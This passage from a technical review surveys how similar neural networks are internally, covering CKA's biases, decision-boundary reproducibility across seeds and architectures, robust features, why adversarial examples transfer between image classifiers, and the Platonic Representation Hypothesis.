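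Small samples also inflate the score. Two layers of 512 units whose outputs are unrelated random numbers have a CKA of about 0.84 on 100 images and 0.05 on 10,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses bias in the measure. Klabunde and colleagues list other problems reported in earlier work, including that a few images can dominate the result.

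### Decision boundaries across seeds and architectures

Comparing predictions avoids the problem of coordinates. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared networks' predictions on both images and mixtures of images. They drew 500 random triples of CIFAR-10 training images. Each triple defines a plane in image space, and they recorded each network's predictions at 2,500 points on it. Their reproducibility score is the share of points at which two networks predict the same class.

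The table compares separate training runs of the same architecture. Sharpness-aware training keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly.

| Architecture | Test accuracy, standard training | Reproducibility, standard training | Reproducibility, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| VGG-19 | 93.1% | 80.9% | 84.2% |
| ViT | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
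| MLP-Mixer | 82.0% | 66.5% | 68.1% |

Wider convolutional networks were more reproducible. Convolutional networks with different architectures had very similar decision regions, with or without shortcuts that skip layers. The regions of the ViT, the MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network differed substantially from those of the convolutional networks and from one another.

Some of the differences may be due to accuracy rather than architecture. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that a ResNet-18 and a ViT make similar predictions on test images but have dramatically different decision boundaries. But the ResNet-18 is 95.3% accurate and the ViT 75.5%, so they can agree on at most about 80% of test images. Better-trained transformers might have boundaries closer to those of convolutional networks.

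The score also provides little information about adversarial examples. Two CIFAR-10 images are typically about 20 apart in ℓ2 distance. If the 2,500 points form a 50 by 50 grid, neighbouring points are roughly 0.5 apart, which is the largest perturbation Ilyas and colleagues allowed. The planes also run between photographs, whereas an attack usually moves in a direction along which photographs hardly vary. Two networks could therefore score highly and still have different weaknesses. This is a concern for the measure used by Crawford and colleagues, who cite the similarity of boundaries across seeds as a reason to treat retrained copies as a guide to features of the data.

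*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured how long an adversarial perturbation had to be to change the classification in MNIST networks trained from five seeds. The length varied less between seeds for a single image than between images for a single seed. The image therefore largely determines the distance to the decision boundary, although two boundaries at the same distance can lie in different directions.

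*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) measures the similarity of two networks by how well adversarial attacks transfer between them. Across 69 architectures, changing the architecture affected similarity more than changing the random initialisation or training settings. This agrees with the pictures of decision regions, but it can't explain why attacks transfer, because the similarity measure is itself based on transfer.

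### Similarity inside networks and robustness

On ordinary photographs, CKA can rate two networks as similar even if they rely on different features, because those features often appear together. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the example of one network that recognises cats by their ears and another that recognises them by their tails. Most photographs that show a cat's tail also show its ears, so both networks respond to the same photographs. Nine ImageNet architectures had an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary photographs.

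*If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) separates features that occur together, such as a cat's ears and tail, by rebuilding images as Ilyas and colleagues did for their robust and non-robust sets. Suppose one network recognizes cats only by their tails and another by their ears. Changing a toucan image to match the first network's representation of a cat should produce a toucan with a cat's tail, and the second network should not respond to the change. The paper then computes CKA on these rebuilt images.

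By this measure, standard networks with different architectures were much less similar than they were on ordinary photographs. Similarity rose as the networks became more robust, and Jones and colleagues suggest that robust networks of any architecture tend towards a universal set of representations. They also found an asymmetry in which a robust network's features overlap with those of many standard networks, much as Springer and colleagues had found for slightly robust networks.

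The measured similarity of standard networks may be somewhat too low. Many different changes to the toucan image would give the target representation, and gradient descent may produce some that exploit flaws specific to one network. A second network would not respond to those changes, even if both networks normally recognise cats by the same fragile patterns. Adversarial training protects against many such flaws, which could account for part of the rise in similarity.

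Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) obtained a similar result on CIFAR-10 with much the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They examined which changes to an image have little effect on either of two networks. They trained two ResNet and two VGG architectures, each from two seeds. The ResNets shared many of these invariances with each other after standard training, and all four architectures did after adversarial training.

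Klabunde and colleagues then tested how general the pattern is. They compared networks trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and a 100-class subset of it, and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. They used CKA and three other measures of representational similarity, one of which is based on whether an image has the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks.

| What they compared | Images | Trend as robustness increases |
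|---|---|---|
| Predicted classes | Ordinary | Agreement falls |
| Predicted classes | Rebuilt | Agreement rises on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 |
| Representations | Ordinary | Similarity rises on ImageNet, with no consistent trend on the other two datasets |
| Representations | Rebuilt | Similarity rises on all three datasets |

Robust networks become more alike in which patterns they respond to, but they agree less often on what a photograph shows. Lower accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because they agreed much less often than they could have at their accuracies.

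The disagreement seems to arise in the last layer. Klabunde and colleagues removed the final classifiers of the most robust ImageNet networks and trained new ones on the same representations. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals, but they agreed with one another more often than the original classifiers of either robust or standard networks did, except where a ResNet-18 was involved. The original classifiers may disagree more because the representations become similar only late in training, which leaves those classifiers too little time to converge.

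More puzzlingly, by three of the four measures, two robust networks' representations were more similar for images on which the networks disagreed than for images on which they agreed. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that such measures are useful for exploration but can't establish by themselves that two networks are alike.

### Why attacks pass between networks that look different inside

Standard networks thus seem less alike inside than robust ones, yet they are the ones best known for sharing adversarial examples. They can share them partly because an attack on pixels doesn't depend on internal coordinates. In the example of networks A and B, the attack transfers perfectly although the same units hold different numbers. But CKA already ignores rotations and reorderings, so such differences in coordinates can't explain the low CKA on rebuilt images.

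A second reason is that similarity measures summarise a whole representation, whereas an attack needs only one direction that works on both networks. Springer and colleagues suggested that a few very vulnerable shared features may be enough for an attack to transfer. CKA would hardly be affected by these features if they vary little across ordinary images.

Transfer depends on how fragile the target is as well as on how much the two networks share. In the linear model of transfer, an attack works if $\varepsilon\cos\theta>d_t$, where $\varepsilon$ is the attack's budget and $d_t$ is the distance to the target's boundary. Suppose two standard networks have little in common, with $\cos\theta=0.2$, but the target's boundary is only 0.1 away. Any budget above 0.5 is enough. If two robust networks have $\cos\theta=0.8$ and the target's boundary is 1 away, the attack needs a budget above 1.25.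 Attacks can therefore transfer more easily between standard networks even when those networks share less.

The conflict is also smaller than it appears, because in tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks on a standard ResNet-50 rarely fooled standard networks with other architectures unless the attacker used a method designed to make attacks transfer.

These comparisons don't show what the shared directions are. They could be fragile patterns in the data, or they could be a common way of responding to robust patterns, as in the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues.

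### Convergence on the world or on a dataset

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argue that as models grow and learn more tasks, their representations are becoming more alike and converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality, as images and text would both be partial views of the same world. Gupta and colleagues point out that if the hypothesis is right, even attacks on internal representations might one day transfer between models.

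Klabunde and colleagues' results count against a strong version of the convergence claim, in which every part of a network converges. They found the trend in ordinary representations on one dataset but not on two others, and predictions diverged even where representations became more similar. However, they varied robustness rather than model size or the number of tasks, so they didn't test the central claim about growth. A high CKA score may come from a small sample or from features that merely occur together, and the proof in *Contravariance Theory* means that a low score doesn't rule out convergence.

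Shared non-robust features could be evidence for the hypothesis if they reflect the structure of the world, but they could also reflect how the dataset was collected. Fragility alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. The texture of a dog's nose is a fragile feature, but it is a real property of dogs. A compression artifact that happens to be more common in photographs of ships would be equally fragile, and training wouldn't favor one kind of feature over the other.

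There is good evidence that the data affect how similarly networks learn. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) reports that networks learn to classify the images of a real dataset in much the same order, even when they have different architectures or train on different samples from the same source. Stronger architectures first learn the images that weaker ones can learn, then harder ones. On some synthetic datasets, however, even networks with the same architecture learn the examples in different orders. Shared training methods are therefore not enough to produce the agreement, which depends on something in the real data. That could still be a quirk of the source, which different samples from it would share.

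Comparisons of networks trained on different datasets are more informative, and they suggest that networks converge only partly. Kornblith and colleagues found that such networks learn similar early layers but not similar later ones. Nanda and colleagues saw the same pattern between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and found that adversarial training increased the similarity at every layer. But both CIFAR datasets come from the same larger collection of small web images, so even this similarity may not extend to photographs from other sources.

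The best evidence that the shared features are not specific to one training dataset is that attacks also affect people and CLIP, which did not learn from that dataset. But CLIP responded mainly to attacks from slightly robust networks, so the features that transfer most widely are not the most fragile ones, which seem to depend heavily on the architecture and training method.

Shared non-robust features are so far mainly evidence that networks converge on the regularities of a dataset. Some of those regularities probably belong to the visible world, but nobody has measured how many. Researchers could test this directly by training networks on two sets of photographs of the same classes, taken with different cameras and compressed differently, and counting how often targeted attacks transfer between the networks. Attacks should transfer when they exploit patterns in the objects, but not when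 they exploit traces of the cameras or the compression.
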